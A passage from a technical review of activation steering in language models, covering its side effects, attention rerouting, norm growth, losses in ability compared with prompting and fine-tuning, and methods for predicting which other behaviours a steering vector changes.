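Side effects also depend on how many features lie near the steering vector. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines damage as the average squared change along all directions other than the target. Suppose there are ten such directions. A unit steering vector with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to nine of them and 0 to the tenth causes damage of 9 × 0.36/10 = 0.324. If it has that similarity to only one of them and 0 to the rest, the damage is 0.036. Steering into a cluster of features therefore changes more of them than a step of the same length elsewhere.

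Nguyen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's accuracy on six benchmarks fell as this measure rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. That fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, since stronger steering would raise the measure and could lower accuracy for another reason. The measure also covers only the activation at the steering site, not what later layers do.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested the combined effect of overlap and later processing. It steered one known concept at a time in two small models, using directions from sparse autoencoders (networks trained to break activations down into separate features), and measured the other concepts with probes. Steering a concept shifted its own probe as intended, but also significantly shifted probes for unrelated concepts. The pattern was much the same whether or not the concepts were strongly correlated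 in the training data, so co-occurrence probably doesn't fully explain it.

Testing a steering vector on its target behaviour can't show what else the vector contains. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding a random orthogonal direction to vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment hardly changed how well they steered. With ten random directions per vector, the average difference was between 0.06 and 0.16 standard deviations.

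### Attention rerouting

Steering an activation can also change which earlier tokens the model attends to. Suppose steering adds λr to a token's query, where r is the steering vector and λ its strength. The attention score for an earlier token with key k then rises by λ r·k, apart from a constant scaling factor, so attention moves towards tokens whose keys align with r. *DISCO* (2025) derives this effect for query steering.

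Suppose a model solving an arithmetic problem attends to two earlier tokens, a price with key (2, −1) and a filler word with key (0, 1). With the query (1, 0), the scores are 2 and 0, and the price gets 88% of the attention. Adding r = (0, 1) to the query makes both scores 1, and the price gets only 50%. If r had raised both scores by the same amount, the proportions would not have changed, so only the difference between the keys matters.

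Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik tested whether this rerouting explains the loss of ability under steering in *Don't Lose Focus* (ICML 2026). They steered the queries of Llama 3.1 8B towards truthfulness and three other behaviours. With ordinary prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. They call these the focus tokens and the rest the tail. Steering often moved attention from the focus to the tail, and did so more as its strength increased.

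Blocking all rerouting by removing from the steering vector the main directions along which keys vary preserved the model's abilities, but the steering largely stopped working. Removing directions that covered just 20% of the variation was enough to cause this.

They therefore constrained only shifts of attention from focus tokens to tail tokens. For each head, they collected the differences between the keys of focus tokens and tail tokens on 4,000 examples of mathematics, instructions, everyday reasoning and long texts. They found the few directions that accounted for 90% of these differences and projected them out of the steering vector. Attention could still shift among the focus tokens or among the tail tokens. They applied the projection only to the 20% of heads most prone to losing focus, and steered the others as before.

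The table shows the effect on ability. The last column gives the share of the lost accuracy that the projection restored.

| Test | Unsteered | Steered | Steered with projection | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.2% | 22.5% | 66.6% | 84% |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 66.3% | 34.2% | 65.0% | 96% |
| Everyday reasoning (HellaSwag) | 70.5% | 38.3% | 65.2% | 84% |
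| Following instructions (IFBench) | 26.2% | 11.5% | 25.0% | 92% |
| Retrieval from 16K tokens | 97.8% | 72.6% | 88.2% | 62% |

The projection barely reduced the effect of steering on the target behaviours. For example, the score for truthful and informative answers was 46.1 without steering, 66.1 with ordinary steering and 65.9 with the projection. In one mathematics problem, the model's output under ordinary steering was that the cost of a pizza was missing, although it was in the prompt. With the projection, the model solved the problem.

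In the retrieval test, Luo and colleagues hid a piece of information in a long text and steered the model to put its replies in quotation marks. Ordinary steering barely reduced accuracy at 1K tokens, where it was 99.5%, but reduced it much more at 16K. This is probably because a small drop in the right token's attention score matters more when there are many other tokens. If that token scores 9 and 1,000 others score 0, it gets 89% of the attention, and lowering its score to 7 reduces its share to 52%. With 16,000 others, the same change reduces its share from 34% to 6%.

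The experiment is good evidence that rerouting causes much of the damage in this method, because a correction aimed at rerouting removed most of that damage. The losses are probably larger than a weak vector at one layer would cause, since Luo and colleagues steered every layer and chose the strength that best produced the target behaviour. They tested only query steering, and they tested long texts on only one model and one formatting task.

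Adding a vector to the residual stream affects keys, values and the small networks as well as queries, so rerouting may matter less than it does in query steering. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found that freezing all attention scores weakened residual-stream steering of one safety behaviour by only 8.83% across three model families. Sinii and colleagues' vector for the second-to-last layer of their Qwen model also worked mainly without changing attention patterns. Query steering can act only through attention scores, which is why Luo and colleagues could not block rerouting altogether. These results don't show how much rerouting contributes to the side effects of residual-stream steering. Measuring that would require freezing the attention scores and testing abilities other than the target.

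### Longer activations

Adding a vector usually changes an activation's length, or norm, as well as its direction. In the earlier two-dimensional example, steering the activation from (10, 5) to (13, 9) makes it 41% longer, and steering it to (7, 1) makes it 37% shorter.

In a high-dimensional space, a steering vector is often nearly at right angles to the activation, so their lengths combine by Pythagoras's theorem. Adding a vector of length 10 to an activation of length 50 increases the activation's length to only about 51, but adding a vector of length 50 increases it to about 70.7. For weak steering, this growth is proportional to α², so the first-order formula leaves it out.

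The change in length matters because most models rescale the activation to a standard length before each layer processes it. The larger addition increases the length from 50 to 70.7, so rescaling weakens every other feature by about 29%, even if the steering vector doesn't overlap with any of them. The smaller addition weakens them by only 2%. Later layers also add their outputs to a longer residual stream, so those outputs change its direction less than usual.

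Nguyen and colleagues report that large additions can alter the distribution of a model's activations enough to degrade its performance. Norm-preserving methods keep each activation's length constant, but they still have to shrink the original content to strengthen the steered direction.

### States that no prompt produces

Steering might also cause side effects by putting the model into states it never otherwise reaches. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) argues that training shapes a network's response only along directions in which its activations vary during training. Its response in other directions depends mostly on its random initial weights. On that view, J could be nearly arbitrary for part of a steering vector.

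Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that, with probability 1, a steered state matches no state that a prompt can produce. A model has a limited number of possible prompts, and each produces one particular activation at a given layer and token, so these activations are isolated points in a continuous space. A shift not chosen to hit one of these points has zero probability of landing exactly on one, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly 0.37.

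The proof assumes that the functions inside the layers are smooth in a strict sense, which holds for the common function GELU. It also assumes that training starts from random weights and runs for a finite number of steps, and that the arithmetic is exact. For a difference-of-means vector, it requires at least two examples on each side of the contrast set. With only one on each side, a match is easy to construct, because h⁻ + (h⁺ − h⁻) = h⁺. Mishra and colleagues also showed that when a vector is chosen to match a prompt at one token, the states almost surely differ again at the next.

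The researchers tested the claim on three models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer, using one vector for a safety behaviour, one for a character trait and ten prompts for each. A search algorithm tried every token in the vocabulary at each position to find the text that produces a given activation. It recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations, but for steered ones it found no match even for the first token. When the researchers instead took the nearest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, even with strong steering. The model replied to that reconstructed prompt as it would without steering.

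The search only covered prompts of the same length, so a further experiment added up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before the test question. With enough examples, the model began to show the behaviour, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. A prompt and a vector can lead to similar behaviour through different internal states.

The theorem gives little information about how unusual a steered state is. It applies equally to a steering strength of 0.000001, which would not noticeably change any reply. An activation that matches no prompt exactly can still be closer to some prompt's activation than the activations of two paraphrases are to each other. In the tests, steered activations were much farther from the nearest token than unsteered ones were, but Mishra and colleagues leave the question of near-matches to future work.

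Exact arithmetic is also an idealisation. A vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each can take 2^65,536 different values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible 3,900-token prompts than that, so some of them must share an activation at their last token. This doesn't mean that a steered activation matches one produced by any prompt, and Mishra and colleagues found no matches in a model with 4-bit weights either. But an event with probability zero over the real numbers doesn't necessarily have probability zero over the numbers computers store.

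Unfamiliar states are not necessarily harmful. The theorem also covers random directions, and there is no reason to expect them to resemble anything in ordinary text. When Ong and colleagues steered with random directions, behaviour scores changed by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for a typical significant side effect of a real behaviour vector. If unfamiliar states were the main cause, random directions should have done at least as much damage. The difference suggests that most of the measured side effects come from learned connections between behaviours.

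## How much ability and text quality does steering cost, and do prompting and fine-tuning cost less?

How much steering reduces a model's ability and text quality depends mainly on the steering strength. A weak vector may leave test scores almost unchanged, while a strong one can make the model repeat itself. A measurement of this loss therefore means little without the size of the steering effect.

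### A common scale for strength

To compare settings across layers and models, Raj reports relative strength, the length of the added vector divided by the usual length of an activation:

η = |α| ‖v‖ / r

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector and r is the average length of unsteered activations at the same layer. If the vector has length 4 and the activations have an average length of 40, an α of 2 gives η = 8/40 = 0.2. Raj also rescales the vectors for different behaviours at a layer to a common length, so that a given α adds a vector of the same length for each behaviour.

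Relative strength (η) correlates fairly well with damage. Across Raj's four models, its rank correlation with the loss in predicting ordinary text was 0.82, where 1 would mean that the stronger intervention always did more harm. Within single models, the correlation ranged from 0.56 for Llama 2 to 0.91 for Llama 3.1. An operator can use η to compare settings, but no value is safe for every model.

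### Steering within a loss limit

Raj asked how strongly an operator can steer a model before it loses more than a fixed amount of ability. Raj steered the seven behaviours from the control tests both up and down in the same four models. For each of the 56 combinations, Raj chose the layer by its effect on the behaviour alone, then tried strengths (α) from 0.5 to 2 at that layer and kept the one with the largest effect that stayed within the limit. If no strength was both useful and within the limit, Raj left α at zero.

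Raj set limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points on the loss of accuracy in three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing how an everyday situation continues). To allow for chance, the lower end of the 95% interval for the change in accuracy had to stay within the limit on every test.

Raj then froze the settings and tested them on new questions. A setting passed if the behaviour still clearly moved in the intended direction and the scores on all three ability tests still met the limit.

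| Loss limit | Combinations with nonzero steering (of 56) | Passed both tests | Share of nonzero settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

The percentages leave out combinations where Raj found no usable strength. With the 1-point limit, only 9 of all 56 combinations (16%) passed. Preserving ability was the main obstacle, since 23 of the 24 nonzero settings changed the behaviour. With the 3-point limit, 48 of 55 settings changed the behaviour and 44 preserved ability.

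Some of the failures at 1 point may occur because the test is strict, as Raj acknowledges. If steering turns 30 right answers into wrong ones and 30 wrong answers into right ones on a set of 1,500 questions, accuracy is unchanged. But the 95% interval for the change runs from about −1.01 to +1.01 points, so the setting fails. Choosing the strongest setting within the limit probably adds to the failures, because some of the chosen settings will have met the limit by chance.

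With the 3-point limit, 12 of 14 settings passed for Qwen2.5 and 8 of 14 for Mistral. Llama 3.1 often lost the most on MMLU, while the other three models often lost the most on HellaSwag, so an operator who checked only one of these tests could easily miss the largest loss.

### Losses outside the protected tests

Raj ran the settings chosen under the 3-point limit on two tests not used to choose them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 10.2 points on average, more than three times the limit. On Wikipedia text, perplexity rose by 6.6%, so the typical probability the models gave to the actual next token fell by about 6%.

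The mathematics result is imprecise. Raj used 64 problems, so a drop of 10 points is six or seven problems, and the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 settings. Every setting used the same 64 problems, so averaging over settings doesn't remove the effect of chance in choosing them. A larger loss in mathematics than on the multiple-choice tests is still plausible, because the steered model has to write several steps rather than only compare given answers, and one error can spoil all the steps that follow.

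Raj also had the models answer open-ended questions, 24 for each of three behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored the answers from 0 to 4 without knowing which ones came from steered models. Sycophancy shifted in the direction of steering, from an average of 2.29 without steering to 1.35 under negative steering and 2.77 under positive steering. Refusal responded to steering in only one direction. Hallucination scored 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so steering meant to reduce hallucination slightly increased it. Raj did not check the scores against human ratings.

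These scores also leave out some of the worst text. Raj removed 12 of the 288 sets of answers before scoring because at least one answer in each had not ended after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from two settings of Llama 3.1.

Steering can also have less effect on subjects the vector wasn't built from. Raj built one sycophancy vector from questions about language-processing research and another from questions about politics, then tested each on the other subject. In the nine cases with a clear effect on the original subject, the median effect on the other subject was 46.5% as large. The operator may then need to steer more strongly to get the same change in behaviour, and stronger steering reduces the model's ability more.

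### Effect and quality in the same text

A summary shows both how far steering moved the target property and how much it degraded the text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters as the models summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. The researchers used difference-of-means vectors for properties such as sentiment and readability.

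The table shows the results of steering for readability. GPT-5 mini, another OpenAI model, rated the summaries from 0 to 1 for simplicity, faithfulness to the source and fluency. Each figure is an average over 250 samples.

| Steering strength α | Simplicity | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| −1.5 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| −1.0 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| −0.5 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
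| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2.0 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

Increasing the steering strength α beyond a moderate level adds little to the intended effect but causes most of the damage to the text. An α of 0.5 made the summaries as simple as they would get, with almost no loss of quality. In the other direction, an α of −1 lowered simplicity by 0.63, and faithfulness and fluency by 0.04 each. An α of −2 lowered simplicity by only another 0.11, but lowered faithfulness by a further 0.21 and fluency by a further 0.56.

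Braun and colleagues found that as steering strength increased, the models first invented facts that suited the steered property, then repeated words associated with it. In one test, the smallest Llama model summarised an article about the airline Finnair, which had faced criticism over its claims about flying through Ukrainian airspace. With positive steering at α = 1.5, the summary stated that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". Such a sentence is fluent, so a fluency score won't reflect the error. Invented facts were more common with sentiment steering than with readability steering, and strong steering damaged larger models less.

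Prompting did much less damage. For each property, Braun and colleagues added a short instruction, such as a request for simple language, and found a negligible effect on text quality. On the smallest Llama model, they measured sentiment from −1 to 1:

- a neutral prompt gave −0.08
- a prompt asking for an optimistic summary gave 0.27
- the vector with the neutral prompt gave 0.20 at α = 1 and 0.79 at α = 2

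The steering vector could produce a much larger change than the instruction, but only at a strength that lowered text quality. On larger models, the two methods had similar effects. Braun and colleagues tried many steering strengths but only one wording per instruction, so a better prompt might have had a larger effect.

### Steering beside prompts and fine-tuning

Neither of these studies compared steering with fine-tuning. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test for activation steering, prompting and fine-tuning with 500 target concepts. The model answers ordinary instructions while trying to bring in a given concept, and another language model scores the answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (R) and fluency (F). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

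O = 3 / (1/C + 1/R + 1/F)

The overall score is zero if any of the three component scores is zero, so a fluent, relevant answer that lacks the concept scores 0. Component scores of 1, 2 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5.

In this test, simple baselines steered better than directions from sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly dispute that result in *Steering LLMs?*. When they used labelled data to select and label the directions, sparse autoencoders performed almost as well as LoRA on the same benchmark. So a method's rank can depend on how carefully researchers set it up.

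*AxBench* measures side effects only through relevance and fluency. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built SteerScope, a broader suite of 15 metrics. Eleven measure side effects, including losses in knowledge, mathematics, language understanding and instruction following, and changes in truthfulness, social bias and safety behaviour. Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods on two Google models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Nineteen intervene on activations, and the other four are two kinds of prompting, LoRA and supervised fine-tuning.

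To combine the side effects, they divide the loss on each metric by the metric's range and take the average:

S = (1/11) Σⱼ (xⱼ(0) − xⱼ(α)) / sⱼ

where xⱼ(0) and xⱼ(α) are the scores on metric j without and with steering, and sⱼ is the range of possible scores. They reverse the sign for metrics on which a lower score is better. A value of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points of the range.

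No activation method beat the better of the two prompting methods on the target without larger combined side effects. The strongest activation method was A-PSR, a trained method that adapts the steering strength to each token. It raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of a possible 2 on the 9B model, with a combined loss of 0.12, and by 1.20 points on the 2B model, with a loss of 0.11. Methods that train the intervention generally had better trade-offs than those that only compute a direction from activations.

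The next table covers a smaller test of 50 concepts with English instructions. It shows the change from the unsteered model on three scales from 0 to 2, where a negative loss is an improvement. In the first method, a larger language model writes a separate prompt for each concept. The second method inserts the concept into a fixed sentence. DiffMean is ordinary difference-of-means steering.

| Method | Concept gain, 2B | Relevance loss, 2B | Fluency loss, 2B | Concept gain, 9B | Relevance loss, 9B | Fluency loss, 9B |
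|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

Of the methods that have a large effect, the custom prompt loses the least text quality. DiffMean gained 0.46 in concept score on the 9B model but lost almost as much in relevance. Prompting can also reduce relevance. The fixed prompt tells the model to mention the concept even when it has nothing to do with the question, and relevance fell by 0.51 on the 9B model.

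Both forms of fine-tuning reduced relevance more than the custom prompt did. On the 2B model, they also had a somewhat larger effect than the prompt. On the 9B model, they had a smaller effect and reduced fluency more. Yang and colleagues limited supervised fine-tuning to save computation, so its figures come from only 13 concepts on the 2B model and 15 on the 9B model.

How activation steering compares with LoRA depends on the model. On the 2B model, only two activation methods had a larger effect than LoRA. On the 9B model, seven did, and A-PSR gained 0.59 more than LoRA with about the same losses. Training settings may have contributed to this difference. Yang and colleagues trained LoRA with a learning rate more than five times as high on the 9B model as on the 2B model, and LoRA had a smaller effect on the 9B model.

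### Other languages and weak steering

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, without changing the interventions. The interventions mostly kept their effect on the target, but their side effects often grew. With DiffMean on the 2B model, the concept gain stayed at 0.31, while the relevance loss rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the fluency loss from 0.26 to 0.58. LoRA's relevance loss rose from 0.30 to 0.47.

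They also calculated how much of the gain in the *AxBench* score each method kept in the new languages.

| Method | Kept on 2B | Kept on 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Custom prompt | 100% | 95% |
| LoRA | 92% | 94% |
| A-PSR | 92% | 96% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68% | 83% |
| DiffMean | 46% | 88% |

The differences are much smaller on the larger model. An operator who tests a steering vector only in English may still underestimate how much it degrades the model for users of other languages.

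Weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target. On the 2B model, some vectors raised MMLU accuracy at low strength. When Yang and colleagues reversed the direction, the improvement disappeared or turned into a loss. If slight disturbance were helpful in general, both directions would have raised accuracy, so the gains probably came from a connection between the concept and the knowledge test. Even welcome gains like these are side effects, and they complicate the combined score because an improvement on one metric can hide a loss on another.

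### What could change the ranking

The first uncertainty is how to combine the metrics. A-PSR raised the *AxBench* score more than the custom prompt did, by 1.18 against 1.03 on the 9B model and by 0.95 against 0.84 on the 2B model. That score includes A-PSR's larger effect on the target but not losses in abilities such as mathematics.

Yang and colleagues weighted all eleven side effects equally, but few operators would care equally about each. They therefore recalculated the combined score with a million random sets of weights and counted how often the custom prompt was unbeaten, meaning that no other method at any strength had both a larger effect and smaller side effects. With all sets of weights equally likely, the prompt was unbeaten in 99.8% of cases on the 2B model and 99.9% on the 9B model. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, it was unbeaten in 88.6% and 92.1% of cases,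 respectively.

Being unbeaten doesn't show much, however, because a prompt with almost no effect and no side effects would probably be unbeaten too. The custom prompt doesn't beat A-PSR either, because A-PSR has a larger effect, so the choice between them depends on how much the operator values the extra gain. The average also doesn't show how the losses are distributed. A combined loss of 0.12 could mean 12 points on each of the eleven metrics, or 66 points on two and none on the other nine.

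The choice of layer may have put some activation methods at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues used layer 20 for all single-layer methods because several had been developed for that layer. Layer 20 is 48% of the way through the 9B model but 77% of the way through the 2B model. The layers Raj selected for four other models were all between 35% and 70% of the way through.

Comparing two versions of the same method supports this concern. A-PSR steers every layer, while S-PSR steers only layer 20. On the 9B model, S-PSR gained 1.22 in concept score, not far below A-PSR's 1.41. On the 2B model, S-PSR gained only 0.78, compared with 1.31 for A-PSR, and lost 0.38 in fluency, compared with 0.07. An earlier layer might therefore have improved the single-layer methods on the 2B model. The choice of layer can't explain the whole result, because no method beat the custom prompt on the 9B model either,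 where layer 20 is near the middle.

Strength was less of a handicap for the activation methods. Yang and colleagues could choose from 14 strengths for most of them, but had one wording for each prompt. They also picked the strengths for the tables on the same kind of English instructions that they used for testing, which may slightly inflate the activation methods' results.

The comparison also depends on the amount of training data. The results in the tables used 144 labelled examples per concept. In a separate test with 24, the custom prompt led even by the *AxBench* score, with a gain of 1.06 on the 9B model, compared with 0.91 for A-PSR and 0.09 for LoRA. Prompting needs no labelled examples, so it has an advantage when an operator has little data.

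The training examples may account for some of the lost relevance. Yang and colleagues had them written using the *AxBench* instructions, which ask for a response related to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". A method trained on such examples may learn to stray from the question because the examples do. The instructions for writing the custom prompts contain a similar allowance, so it doesn't clearly favour prompting or the trained methods, but an operator with more coherent examples might see smaller losses.

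The kind of target probably explains much of the difference between these results and those on summaries. Difference-of-means steering was often as effective as prompting in Braun and colleagues' study, but much less effective than prompting in SteerScope, which calls the method DiffMean. Braun and colleagues steered properties such as sentiment and readability, which can affect the wording of any sentence. SteerScope's 500 concepts come from a list of sparse-autoencoder features, and many have no natural place in the answer to an unrelated question. Braun and colleagues likewise conclude that steering suits broad properties of a text, while prompting is better for complex, specific instructions.

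Finally, the models tested are small, with none above 70 billion parameters. Braun and colleagues found that steering and prompting both work better on larger models, but that prompting improves more. That trend favors prompting, but larger models also suffer less damage from steering. The scores are also imprecise for individual answers. In the *AxBench* validation, which Yang and colleagues describe, five people each rated 30 outputs. The language model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 between the human raters.

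### What steering adds to a prompt

Steering has a continuous strength setting that prompting lacks. In the readability table, changing one number lowers simplicity from 0.80 to 0.41 to 0.17, and an operator could choose any strength in between. With a prompt, the operator has to find a new wording and can't know in advance how much the effect will change. Needing a large effect is not by itself a reason to prefer steering, since the fixed prompt had a slightly larger effect than A-PSR on the 9B model.

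A steering vector also takes up no space in the context window. A 300-token instruction adds 300 entries to the key-value cache at every layer, and the model has to compute these entries before it can answer, unless it can reuse them from an earlier request. Steering takes one vector addition per steered token at each steered layer.

Braun and colleagues found that pairing each steering vector with a matching instruction gave the strongest control. On Gemma 3 12B, the combination shifted sentiment by about 0.5 at a steering strength of α = 0.5, while the vector alone needed an α of about 1.5. The lower strength avoids much of the damage that appears at higher ones. Above α = 1, however, the combination can harm the text more than the vector alone does.

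## Which other behaviours change, and can this be predicted?

Steering one behaviour usually changes many others, including some that seem unrelated. Ability tests and fluency scores miss many of these changes. The most detailed measurements come from Ong and colleagues, who steered dozens of behaviours one at a time and scored the replies for all 67 behaviours on their list.

### How one side effect is measured

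The list covers behaviours that matter in a deployed assistant, such as asking clarifying questions, giving examples, showing empathy, writing tests for code and declining borderline requests. For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues computed a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts. They kept a vector only if it reliably changed the behaviour it was computed for, which left 52 vectors each for Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B and 47 for Qwen2.5-7B. Behaviours without a working vector stayed on the list as possible side effects.

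The researchers wrote six sets of 16 prompts to give each side effect a chance to appear. One set has ambiguous requests, such as "Book me a flight." The others cover coding, questions about a document, upset users, creative writing, and borderline requests that can show whether the model refuses too little or too much.

For each vector, they found the widest range of steering strengths at which the text stayed coherent. They then generated four replies to every prompt at each of five evenly spaced strengths in that range. This produced about 128,000 replies per steered model. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored each reply for every behaviour, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

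The results form a matrix with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each scored behaviour. For example, suppose the text stays coherent when the initiative vector is applied at strengths from −0.02 to 0.02, measured as fractions of an activation's typical length. On one prompt, the average scores for giving examples at five evenly spaced strengths in this range are 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. A line through these points has a slope of 0.4/0.04 = 10, and multiplying the slope by the width of the range, 0.04, gives a shift of 0.4 points. If half of the 96 prompts show this shift and the other half show none, the matrix entry is 0.2.

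Each matrix entry therefore compares the strongest negative steering with the strongest positive steering. Steering in only one direction should produce about half as large a change from the unsteered model. Ong and colleagues counted an entry as a side effect if the slopes were consistent enough across prompts to pass a statistical test adjusted for the thousands of entries in each matrix.

### How common the side effects are

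The table shows the side effects that passed this test. The shifts are in points on the scoring scale.

| Model | Behaviours steered | Pairs with a side effect | Side effects per steered behaviour | Median shift | Shifts above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 52 | 33% | 22 | 0.20 | 7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 52 | 49% | 32 | 0.25 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 50% | 33 | 0.25 | 22% |

The smallest shift the researchers could typically detect was between 0.10 and 0.12 on all three models, so the lower share on Gemma-3-4B doesn't come from less sensitive measurement. It may come partly from weaker steering. Gemma-3-4B's text stayed coherent only up to strengths of 0.008 to 0.06, depending on the vector, compared with 0.3 to 0.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. This difference in strength also makes the sizes of the shifts hard to compare between models.

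Some of the largest side effects are easy to understand. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards minimal answers lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92, and steering towards analogies raised the score for explaining things simply to novices by 0.89. The largest side effect is harder to guess, as a vector for explaining policies clearly when declining a request raised initiative, the tendency to offer unrequested suggestions, by 1.09. Vectors also differ in how many behaviours they affect. On this model, the vector for detecting harmful intent shifted only 9 others, a quarter as many as the vector for initiative.

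Random directions hardly moved the scores, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. That check covered just six cases, but other evidence also suggests that the side effects are real. When Ong and colleagues rebuilt each matrix from two separate halves of the prompts, the entries ranked similarly in both versions, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.86. The 100 largest effects in each half almost always had the same sign in the other.

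The scores are less certain. A second language model ranked replies much as the first did, with a correlation of 0.93, but human agreement was uneven. One of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the model's scores, starting from ratings that a language model had drafted. The correlation with the model's scores reached the target of 0.70 for only four behaviours, including empathy and the use of analogies. The matrix is therefore better evidence that steering changes replies consistently than that people would notice each change or describe it the same way.

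### More elaborate or more terse

One pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix on each model. Some vectors make replies more elaborate, raising initiative, examples and step-by-step explanation together while lowering brevity and punchiness, and others do the reverse.

Such a pattern needs only one number for each vector and one for each scored behaviour. Suppose the numbers are 2 for the initiative vector, −1.5 for the minimal-answer vector, 0.4 for giving examples and −0.3 for punchiness. Multiplying each vector's number by each behaviour's number predicts that steering initiative raises examples by 0.8 and lowers punchiness by 0.6, and that steering towards minimal answers lowers examples by 0.6 and raises punchiness by 0.45. This example uses four numbers to predict four side effects, but a matrix with thousands of entries needs only about a hundred numbers.

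The scoring model could have produced this elaborate–terse pattern by giving longer replies higher scores on everything, so Ong and colleagues also scored unsteered replies. The strongest pattern in those replies accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variance. When they removed the part of each score that reply length would predict in unsteered text, the elaborate–terse pattern remained just as strong. The vectors that followed this pattern most closely changed reply length the most, but they also changed the content of the replies.

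An operator who knows that a vector makes replies more elaborate can therefore guess many of its side effects, but between 43% and 50% of the individual side effects depend more on other influences than on this pattern. On the two Gemma models, the four main safety-related behaviours, which include refusal, depend mostly on those other influences. On Qwen2.5-7B they follow the pattern more closely, so a vector for longer explanations might affect refusals more on Qwen than on Gemma.

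### Effects with opposite signs

When steering towards one behaviour increases another, steering towards the second often increases the first, but sometimes reduces it. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with a side effect in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign: 39 pairs on Gemma-3-4B, 95 on Gemma-3-12B and 53 on Qwen2.5-7B. A stricter test of whole pairs confirmed all 39 on Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 with enough data on Gemma-3-12B, and 46 of the 53 on Qwen2.5-7B.

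Researchers often use cosine similarity to judge whether one vector will interfere with another. For these pairs, it must get one of the two signs wrong because the cosine is the same in either order, as in the earlier two-dimensional example.

Ong and colleagues tested how well cosine similarity predicts the matrix entries for a behaviour when the prediction rule is fitted without that behaviour. It explained about 6% of the variance on Gemma-3-4B, 1% on Gemma-3-12B and 19% on Qwen2.5-7B. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%. The best version depended on the model, and identifying it required the measured matrix, which an operator who needs a prediction doesn't have.

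### Forecasting from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues also forecast side effects without steering the model. They learn proxies for the readout uⱼ and the Jacobian J from ordinary replies, then use them to estimate the first-order side effect from the earlier formula, αuⱼᵀJvᵢ.

They collected 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered replies per model and recorded the activations at two layers, the one where they would steer and another four or five layers later. For each behaviour j, they trained a linear probe rⱼ to predict its score from the later activation. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. For a steering vector vᵢ, the forecast is

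rⱼᵀWvᵢ

W estimates what the vector becomes after passing through the layers in between, and the probe measures how much of behaviour j the result contains. A positive probe reading means that j is predicted to increase, and a negative one that it will decrease. Swapping the two behaviours changes both the vector and the probe, so the two predictions for a pair can have opposite signs. The method needs only a probe for the behaviour it forecasts, so it also covers behaviours that nobody has managed to steer.

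The researchers tested the method by predicting each vector's side effects without using that vector's measured row of the matrix. The main test covered only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. The table shows the average correlation between the predicted and measured rankings of side effects, and how often each method predicted the right sign for the tenth of side effects that it predicted would be largest.

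| Model | Ranking, forecast | Ranking, cosine | Signs right, forecast | Signs right, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.354 | 0.145 | 68% | 66% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.393 | 0.135 | 78% | 75% |
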